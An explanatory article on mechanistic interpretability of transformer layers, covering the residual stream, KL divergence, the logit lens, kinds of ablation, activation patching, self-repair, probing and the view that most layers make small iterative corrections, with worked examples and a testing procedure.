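# What a single neural network layer computes, and how to test a proposed answer

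## What a layer is and what counts as explaining it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the input passes through a stack of layers. The layers share one design but have different weights, the numbers that training sets. Meta's Llama 2-7B, released in 2023, has 32 layers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure but not the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as specifying "how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers therefore need experiments to find out what a given layer does. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, studies the weights of trained models together with their activations, the numbers a network computes on a particular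 input.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. The most widely used method keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into pieces (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024, *From Tokens to Words*). For example, the tokenizer for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 2-7B). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, and each layer adds to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the resulting vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

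Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite. Their experiments covered only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the stream is also a sum in larger models because the architecture adds each layer's output to it.

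Each layer has two parts. One of them, the attention sublayer, is the only place where information moves between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one, which gives each a match score. A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this process separates into two computations. The query and key weights determine which positions information comes from, while the value and output weights determine what information moves.

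The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons. Each neuron has a row in the first matrix, which determines the input pattern that activates it, and a column in the second, which determines what it adds to the stream. Many recent models use variants of both parts but keep the same overall structure.

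### The update equations

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the usual modern form, the pre-normalisation block. With $h_l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, the two steps are:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

Norm rescales each position's vector to a standard size before a sublayer receives it. It sits inside the brackets, so $h_l$ itself passes through untouched and the layer's whole effect on the stream is an addition. That addition is the layer's update, $u_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$, and it equals the attention output plus the MLP output. For a model with $L$ layers, summing over the stack gives

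$$h_L = h_0 + u_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_{L-1}.$$

This lets researchers experiment on a single layer. They can record its update, measure it, or delete it by setting $h_{l+1} = h_l$, and the next layer still receives a vector of the right shape. They also replace the update with an average update or one from another input.

The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. Layer 5 computes its update from a stream that already contains layer 4's update, so deleting layer 4 changes what layer 5 and every later layer add. The size of an update is also a poor measure of its importance, partly because the stream tends to grow with depth, so an update of the same size changes its direction less.

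### Measuring a change in the prediction

Anyone who deletes an update needs a number for how much the output changed. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and has just processed "The cat sat on the". Intact, it gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "floor" 0.1. With one layer deleted it gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the altered distribution $Q$ from the original $P$ is

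$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 \approx 0.085,$$

in units called nats, because the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense: exchanging $P$ and $Q$ here gives 0.092, and the divergences measured after successive layers do not add up like steps along a road.

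Perplexity compares a model's predictions with the actual text, not with the intact model's predictions. The loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. If the next word is "mat", the intact model has a perplexity of $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ and the altered model has a perplexity of 2, the same as an even choice between two tokens. If the next word is "sofa", the figures are 5 and 3.33, so the altered model does better. Over a text in which each ending occurs once, the intact model scores 2.67 and the altered one 2.58. Perplexity can therefore improve slightly even though the deletion changed every prediction. This may be welcome to someone who wants a smaller model, but KL divergence is the better measure for someone asking what the layer did, because increases and decreases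 in loss can cancel in the average that perplexity uses.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give a sense of the scale by feeding Llama 2-7B the word "advanced" in two pieces, although the model's tokenizer has a single token for it. When they split it into "ad" and "vanced", the model's next-token predictions were only 0.05 nats from the normal ones, with sensible continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word.

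### The logit lens

Since the stream has the same length at every depth, one can apply the model's final output step to it early and obtain a prediction from a middle layer:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, the earliest layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle of the stack the eventual answer was often already among the top candidates, and later layers refined the order. There were exceptions. When the text called for repeating the rare word "plasma", the correct token reached the top only in the very last layers, so the information needed to copy it must have been present earlier in a form that the lens did not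 pick up.

The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates as the last one. The additive design encourages this but does not guarantee it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but they did after fitting a separate correction for each layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built a correction from the average effect that a small change at a given layer has on the model's final output. An uninterpretable logit-lens reading is therefore weak evidence that a layer has done nothing. A clear reading shows that a token can be recovered from the stream, but not whether any later layer uses it.

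### Description, role and mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that a full trace of a network's arithmetic on an input is a formal proof that the input yields that output. In that sense every layer already has a complete explanation, but it is too long and unilluminating to be useful for most purposes. The field has not settled on what should count instead. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Much apparent disagreement about layers comes from comparing claims of different strength. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to separate information that is merely present from information that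 a system uses, and a part that matters from a part whose job is known. For a layer, three kinds of claim cover most of what matters. A description states what the layer responds to, a role states what it contributes to the output, and a mechanism states how its weights produce that contribution.

Someone might propose that layer 3 of a hypothetical model joins word pieces into words. The model's tokenizer splits "thimble" into "thim" and "ble", and "humble" into "hum" and "ble".

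As a description, the proposal means that layer 3 makes a distinctive update at the last piece of a split word, one update for "ble" after "thim" and another for "ble" after "hum". Ordinary word pairs could refute it. If the update at "car" differs just as much between "red car" and "blue car", the layer responds to the previous token in general, whether or not that token is a word piece. Even if the description survives this check, it does not show that the model uses the update. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that the models' task did not require.

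The role claim is that later predictions depend on this update to identify the word. If so, deleting the update at "ble" should make the model's later predictions fit "thimble" less well, and copying the update from the "thimble" run into the "humble" run should shift the continuation towards sewing. The claim fails if copying the update doesn't change the continuation. It also fails if deleting the layer raises the KL divergence just as much on text without split words, because the layer then contributes something other than joining. A deletion with no effect is harder to interpret, since other layers may compensate.

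A proposed mechanism has to name the parts of the layer that carry it out. For example, one proposal might be that one head's query and key weights match "ble" to "thim", that its value and output weights copy a marker for "thim" to the position of "ble", and that certain MLP neurons respond to the marker and "ble" together by adding a direction that stands for thimbles. This account is wrong if the match scores computed from the head's weights rank "thim" no higher than unrelated pieces. It is also wrong if disabling that head and those neurons doesn't affect the joining, and no other part has compensated for their loss. Neither result would refute the claim about the layer's role.

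Busigin and Pinter tested something close to this example in Llama 2-7B. They split single-token words into pieces, then measured how closely the stream at the last piece, near the top of the model, resembled the stream for the whole word (a cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match). "Po" plus "or" succeeded at 0.91, while "err" plus "or" failed at 0.48. Across 6,409 such pairs with a shared last piece, copying the attention output of the model's second layer from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap towards the successful word. For pairs with a shared first piece, such as "folder" and "food", the same copy closed 1%, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. They conclude that attention brings over a signal about the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the later one. As a control, they repeated the attention copy on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and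 "a cat", where it closed about 6% of the gap, against 51% for split words on the same measure.

This is good evidence for a role, and it narrows down the mechanism but doesn't fully specify it. Busigin and Pinter also reject the idea that the MLP looks up stored words, because the match rises smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as they scale the MLP's output from zero to full strength. That inference is doubtful because scaling acts on the finished output, and a vector fetched by lookup would fade just as smoothly. Telling the two accounts apart would require intervening on the neurons' inputs. Their method also requires words with a single-token form, so the rare words that tokenizers actually split remain untested.

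Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the same process without running GPT-2 on any text. They broke the attention scores of its first layer into terms that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. For the piece "tarian", the token term in one head ranked "Liber" first in the whole vocabulary, and for "iens" it ranked "sap" first, as in "sapiens". The weights show part of a mechanism, but they can't establish its role, that is, whether GPT-2's predictions depend on it.

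Researchers who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about what layers do. On one view, most layers make small, similar corrections to a prediction that is already forming. On another, layers do different jobs in a fixed order, with the joining of word pieces among the earliest. Some researchers argue that the deep layers of current models do little because of how the models are trained. Others hold that the layer is the wrong unit to explain, because the real computations run through heads, neurons or directions in the stream and cross layer boundaries. Depending on the view, one might expect to be able to remove a layer, replace it with a neighbouring layer or a single matrix, or replace it only with something that carries out the same computation.

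## How removing or patching a layer tests what it does

To ablate a layer, a researcher must replace its output with something, but training doesn't make any particular vector stand for "no contribution". The layer's measured importance depends heavily on whether the replacement is zero, the layer's average output or its output on another text. Many experiments ablate an attention sublayer, an MLP or a single head instead of a whole layer, and they have the same problem.

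### Four kinds of ablation

Let $a(x)$ be a component's output on a text $x$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits such an output into two terms, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is the average output over a reference set of texts and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average on $x$. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

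| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How does the model perform if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | $\mu$ | Does the model need the part of the output that varies with the text? |
| Resample | $a(x')$ for a randomly drawn text $x'$ | What happens if the output is a normal one but belongs to the wrong text? |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the model do with no information about the text from this component? |

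Suppose a component adds nearly the same large value to one direction of the stream on every text, always between 49 and 51 and on average 50. The later layers were trained with that value present. Zero ablation shifts the stream by about 50 and may ruin the predictions, so the component looks vital, whereas mean ablation shifts the stream by at most 1 and makes it look useless. These results are compatible because the model depends on the constant but not on anything the component computes from the text, so a fixed vector could replace the component.

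Zero ablation is a poor test of claims about a layer's role, because those claims are usually about information in the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments but repeated them with mean ablation, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary value for the model.

Mean ablation can give later layers a value they never received in training. For example, if a head writes +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, its mean is near 0. Resampling avoids this because every replacement is a real output, but it inserts false information and disturbs the stream more. If outputs have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean, the mean squared change is $\sigma^2$ under mean ablation and $2\sigma^2$ under resampling, because the old and new values both deviate from the mean.

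### Optimal ablation and what it changed

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. Deletion removes information about the text that later computation needs. Spoofing inserts information that is false or that clashes with the rest of the stream, so that later layers treat the text as a different one or produce values unlike any that occurred in training. Only deletion tells us how important the component was. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant

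$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction with the output of component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as the KL divergence between them. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen without regard to the text can do less expected damage than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, and $a^*$ does the least expected damage of any constant. Resampling draws its value at random, so its expected damage is an average of the expected damage from different constants, which can't be lower than that from the best constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute all damage beyond that from $a^*$ to spoofing.

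They measured the difference in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". This task, called indirect object identification, is a standard test case. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On this task, most of the importance that the older methods assigned to a typical component came from the replacement value.

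Optimal ablation gives the lowest figure by construction, so the low figure alone doesn't make it the right measure. Like mean ablation, it also misses any contribution that is the same on every input. Every sentence in this task calls for a name, so a layer that wrote "a name comes next" on all of them would get an importance near zero, because a constant could replace its output.

Optimal ablation has not become the standard method in later work. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. They compared optimal and mean ablation with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a partner text that differs in the relevant detail. On the same name task in GPT-2 small, one search method found circuits whose distance from the full model's behaviour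 was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants (0 is best, and random circuits scored 0.75). The comparison somewhat favours counterfactual values, because Mueller and colleagues also used them to score the circuits. They add that optimal ablation becomes too slow as models grow.

The choice of replacement matters less when the goal is only to rank components and one stands out. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first layer's MLP ranked first among 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another input.

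### Activation patching, necessity and sufficiency

Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one text and stores an internal value, then runs it on a second text, replaces the corresponding value with the stored one and lets the run continue. If the second text is the sentence above, the first could be the same sentence ending in "John gave the apple to", where the answer is "Mary". If copying one layer's output at the last position from the first run changes the second run's answer from "John" to "Mary", that output carries information about which name to choose.

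The choice of second input to pair with the original determines what a patching experiment can show. As Mueller and colleagues point out, replacing a name with a random one turns the task into a choice between the correct name and a random name. If the two inputs differ in several ways, it is unclear which difference changed the answer.

Copying a component's output from a run that lacks the relevant information into an intact run tests necessity, or whether the model can still answer without the component's normal output. Patching in the other direction tests sufficiency, or whether the component's intact output is enough to restore the answer. For example, two heads might each copy "John" to the last position. If either copy is enough, each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the model needs both copies, each head is necessary but neither is sufficient alone.

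Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a sufficiency test. Li and Janson applied it to GPT-2 XL with prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". When they hid the subject by replacing its token vectors with an optimised constant, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6% to 8.7%. Restoring the normal output of attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of that drop. With the original method, which hides the subject with random noise, no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. The restored outputs are sufficient only with the rest of the prompt and the rest of the network in place.

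A stricter test keeps only the proposed components and replaces everything else. The replacement value matters much more in this test than when only the proposed components are removed. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the results of removing a circuit differed by at most seven percentage points between zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping the circuit and replacing the rest preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The 33% is misleading because many of the zeroed components had been lowering the answer's logit. Zeroing them can raise the logit above its level in the intact model, whatever the circuit contributes.

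### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures of a component's effect on the model's output. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the model's output when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. The direct effect is the change when every later component keeps its output from the intact run, so only the ablated component's addition to the stream differs.

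Because the stream is a sum, the direct effect is easy to calculate. If $w_y$ is the row of the output matrix for the answer token $y$, and $s$ is the scale by which the final normalisation divides the stream, a layer with update $u_l$ adds

$$d_l = \frac{w_y \cdot u_l}{s}$$

to the answer's logit (with the normalisation's fixed gains absorbed into $w_y$). Removing the update has a direct effect of $-d_l$, as long as $s$ stays the same.

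Suppose that a layer adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit. If nothing else changed, removing it would lower the logit by 2.0. In the actual run the logit falls by only 0.8. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the total change minus the change in direct effect, which here is

$$-0.8 - (-2.0) = 1.2.$$

Suppose reading a layer's output through the final matrix shows that it adds 2.0 to the answer's logit, but ablating the layer lowers that logit by only 0.8. Later layers have restored the other 1.2, or 60% of the loss, so the two methods give different estimates of the layer's importance. Ablation can also give the larger estimate. An early layer may add almost nothing to the answer's logit directly and still have a large total effect, because many later layers depend on it.

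Two different explanations fit these numbers. A later layer might have contributed nothing in the intact run and 1.2 after the removal, acting as a backup. Or it might have contributed −1.2 in the intact run, cancelling part of the first layer's output, and nothing after the removal. McGrath and colleagues call the second pattern erasure. The final logit falls by 0.8 in both cases, so distinguishing them requires comparing the later layer's contribution before and after the removal.

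### Experiments on self-repair

McGrath and colleagues studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention and MLP sublayer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, then measured how much every later sublayer's direct contribution changed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

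The relation was closest at layer 23, where a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. At that depth, almost all the compensation came from MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit and now lowered it less. The model compensated even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, the random disabling of units during training, which earlier researchers had suspected teaches models to repair themselves.

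Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on general text instead of whole sublayers on factual prompts. They resample-ablated heads in models from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, using a million tokens of text for most of the smaller models. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of all the models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, later components overcompensated, so the prediction improved after the ablation.

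Part of the repair involved no later layer at all. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after, and no later component responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a head whose direct effect was 0.5. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. In the one head for which Rushing and Nanda plotted this ratio, it exceeded 1 on 91% of the relevant tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They estimated very roughly that normalisation makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

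Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to a few MLP neurons that erase less when the head is removed. In over 40% of the instances they examined for one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in a layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Which neurons did this changed from prompt to prompt, and they doubted that self-repair has one clear explanation.

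Two studies from 2026 suggest that much of the apparent compensation for a removed layer comes from what later layers do normally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded layer updates on about 100,000 tokens without removing anything. In five of seven model families, each layer's update pointed partly against the previous one, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such pattern. When they changed the strength of one layer's update, the opposing part of the next layer's update changed roughly in proportion. Deleting a layer in the five families should therefore also remove some of this opposing part, although a vector that opposes the previous update doesn't necessarily lower the answer's logit.

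Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, directly tested whether later components switch on or continue to respond as before. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two MLP neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer, then set the neurons to a graded series of values on a scale where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the value on the paired statement and 0 is the midpoint.

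The scale also applies to conventional ablation, which sets a neuron to zero. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −4, which puts it four times as far from the midpoint as the normal value for "false". On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was meant to remove.

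Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later neurons and other weight directions that these neurons could influence. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed steadily with the dose, and for 52 of the 68 it rose as the signal weakened. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted intermediate doses well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that activates only when the signal fails would stay flat and then jump, so they conclude that the opposition is always present and that an ablation releases it. This is good evidence against such a backup, but it comes from a single task, and they chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small on the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved the same way.

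Self-repair also has limits. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that models for tabular data can recover from skipped, repeated and swapped layers, but one of them, TabPFN 2.5, typically did not recover from damage to its early layers.

### Information that is present but unused

A common way to find out what a layer contains is to train a linear probe, a regression that predicts some quantity from the stream. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how far a successful probe can mislead. They trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ says which digit. The answer is

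$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 300$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the formula's steps are to compute $16^1 = 16$, divide to get $300/16 = 18.75$, round down to 18, and take the remainder after division by 16, which is 2. The model might compute these intermediate results in order. The models answered 99.8% of held-out questions correctly.

The probes found all these quantities. From the stream at the position of the digit $D$, they predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00, and both the quotient $N/B^D$ and its rounded value with an $R^2$ of 0.96. A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 for $B^D$ and 0.50 for the quotients. However, some of the quantities were also easy to read from networks with random, untrained weights, so the probe results don't establish that the model computes the quotient at this position and passes it on to the positions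 that produce the answer.

Darade and Thorat first used ablation to find out in which layers the answer positions need to attend to the $D$ position. Blocking this attention in all ten layers cut accuracy to 32%. Blocking it only in the last six left accuracy at 99.75%, so the important transfer happens in the first four layers. These results showed that the attention matters, but not what information it carries.

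To find that out, they patched this route by giving the answer positions the attention keys and values of the $D$ position from a second question, leaving everything else unchanged. When the second question differed only in $D$, the model gave that question's answer 99.84% of the time. When it differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, the model kept its original answer every time. If the route carried the quotient, a different $N$ would have changed the answer. The route instead carries information about which digit to report, although quotients can also be read from the $D$ position.

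A keep-only test gave a consistent result. With only about 20% of the candidate attention connections kept, the models still answered 93.4% of questions correctly, and those connections carried $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the answer positions mostly separately. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the answer positions combine the three, so the models may still compute a quotient there. The models are also small and perform only one task. But one clear case is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it.

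### Separating content from disturbance

Even a large total effect may be weak evidence of what a component computes, because some points in a network are sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, checked for this in image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba, another way of moving information between positions. After mean-ablating an attention or Mamba sublayer, they shuffled the coordinates of the resulting change to the stream and ran the experiment again. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the sublayer computed.

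In the smallest model, the most damaging single ablation reduced accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points, while the shuffled versions reduced it by 1.29 points on average. In an ordinary ablation study, this sublayer would have ranked as the most important in the model, but the damage is not evidence about its content. The control can detect when content matters, because in DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, one real ablation reduced accuracy by 4.2 points more than its shuffled counterpart.

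Testing sublayers one at a time also missed their combined effect. Removing all six attention sublayers of the smallest model caused a 20.6-point drop, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each one separately. Shuffled changes of equal size, which kept the alignment between sublayers, caused a 7.8-point drop.

Shuffling is an imperfect control. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation, probably because it moved large values into coordinates that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore added a control that randomly flips signs but leaves every magnitude in place. They also used ten shuffles per sublayer, because a single shuffle could be misleading.

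### A procedure for testing a proposed role

The steps below use the earlier hypothetical claim that layer 3 joins word pieces, such as "thim" and "ble".

1. Write down the prediction before the main experiment. It should name the texts on which the layer matters, the texts on which it doesn't, the measure, the expected size of the effect and the result that would refute the claim. One might predict that ablating layer 3 at "ble" raises the KL divergence of later predictions by at least 0.1 nats, and by less than 0.02 on ordinary two-word phrases. A small pilot can supply the thresholds.
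2. Build pairs of texts that differ only in the relevant information, such as the same sentence with "thimble" and with "humble". Check that the intact model handles both, and set some pairs aside.
3. Ablate the layer's update at "ble" with the mean over comparable texts, then with resampled updates. If only zero ablation does damage, the layer probably supplies a constant.
4. Run the control interventions. Add shuffled and sign-flipped changes of the same size at the same place, with several random draws of each, and repeat the real ablation on phrases without split words. The claim survives only if the real ablation on split words does clearly more damage than any of these.
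5. Patch in both directions between the two texts of each pair. Each copied update should shift the continuation towards the word it came from. Also patch from a text that differs only in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the thimble, which should leave the continuation unchanged.
6. Calculate the direct and total effects, and record which later components changed. If the total effect is small, ablate layer 3 together with those components before concluding that it does nothing.
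7. Repeat the decisive tests on the pairs set aside, compare the results with the written prediction, and report the tests that failed along with those that succeeded.

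## The view that most layers make small, similar corrections

Some researchers think that most layers of a language model do similar work, each making a small correction to a prediction that is already forming. In their view, a deeper model does better mainly because it adds up more corrections. If they are right, layers 14 and 15, for example, often don't have separate jobs, and deleting one or swapping the two should reduce the model's performance only slightly. Researchers first made this argument about image classifiers.

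### Origins in image networks

In a residual network, or ResNet, each block adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, rewrote such a network as a collection of paths. With two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an input $y_0$, the output is

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

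With two blocks, the signal can pass through both, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. A network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. A conventional network doesn't add a block's input to its output, so it has only one path.

Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from a trained ResNet with 54 blocks. No single deletion noticeably changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, except for deletions of the few blocks that shrink the image. By contrast, deleting any layer of VGG, a conventional network, reduced accuracy to chance. The ResNet's error rose smoothly as they deleted or reordered more blocks. Ensembles, groups of models that average their predictions, also lose accuracy gradually as members are removed.

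During training, almost all the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, came through short paths of 5 to 17 blocks. Deleting one of the 54 blocks leaves 81% of the paths of length 10 but only 44% of those of length 30, so most of the paths that carry the gradient survive. When Veit and colleagues trained a network on short paths alone, its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

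The ensemble account doesn't explain why a block still works when earlier blocks are removed or reordered. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that neighbouring blocks estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and later blocks improve it, so when one block is removed, the next still receives an estimate of the same features, only a noisier one. In three of the four stages of a 50-layer ResNet, the average difference between the features after each block and the stage's final features was about zero, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block.

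Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the improvement a direction. If a block adds a small update $u$ to a representation $h$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes by approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h+u) - \mathcal{L}(h) \approx u \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h),$$

so training should favour updates that point against the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$. They measured the cosine between the two and found it negative for every block, especially the later ones. The first blocks behaved differently. In two of four architectures they changed the representation drastically, by up to twice its original length, and deleting them ruined the predictions. The claim about small corrections therefore had an exception for early layers from the start.

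### Three ways to use depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) extended the question to language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They distinguish three regimes by what an extra layer adds. Below, $\ell$ is the number of layers.

| Regime | What an extra layer adds | Expected updates | Expected fall in loss with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional assembly | A new, more abstract level of features | Simple inputs stop changing early | Depends on the data |
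| Procedural assembly | A finer step along a smooth path | Small, with neighbours pointing in similar directions | About $1/\ell^3$ after full training |
| Ensemble averaging | Another noisy estimate of the same change | Small, with neighbours nearly unrelated | About $1/\ell$ |

To tell them apart, Liu and colleagues first measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer, on two million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the stream by close to 90 degrees, and most layers in between turned it by similar, much smaller angles. A statistical analysis of the angles showed two clusters of tokens. The larger, with 99.6% of the tokens, lay near an idealised pattern in which every middle layer turns the stream by 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees. For the other 0.4%, the middle layers hardly turned the stream, and the tokens that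 Liu and colleagues checked in this cluster were the first tokens of documents.

In the Pythia models, the average angle by which a middle layer turned the residual stream shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers, so deeper models made more and smaller updates. If the extra depth served composition, a deeper model would keep the shallow model's early steps and add new ones after them. Neighbouring updates also had little correlation in direction, which is evidence against a smooth path. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results, although in OPT the last layer did not turn the stream far on average.

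They then looked for the effect of depth in the loss. Earlier scaling laws treated a model's size as a single number. Liu and colleagues split it into width $m$, the length of the stream vector, and depth $\ell$, and fitted

$$L = L_0 + c_\ell\,\ell^{-\alpha_\ell} + c_m\,m^{-\alpha_m} + c_D\,D^{-\alpha_D}.$$

Here $D$ is the amount of training data and $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. The fit used 203 data points from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models, after excluding the 40 with the highest losses. The depth exponent $\alpha_\ell$ was $1.2 \pm 0.3$, close to the value of 1 that averaging predicts, and the fitted losses were off by 0.4% on average.

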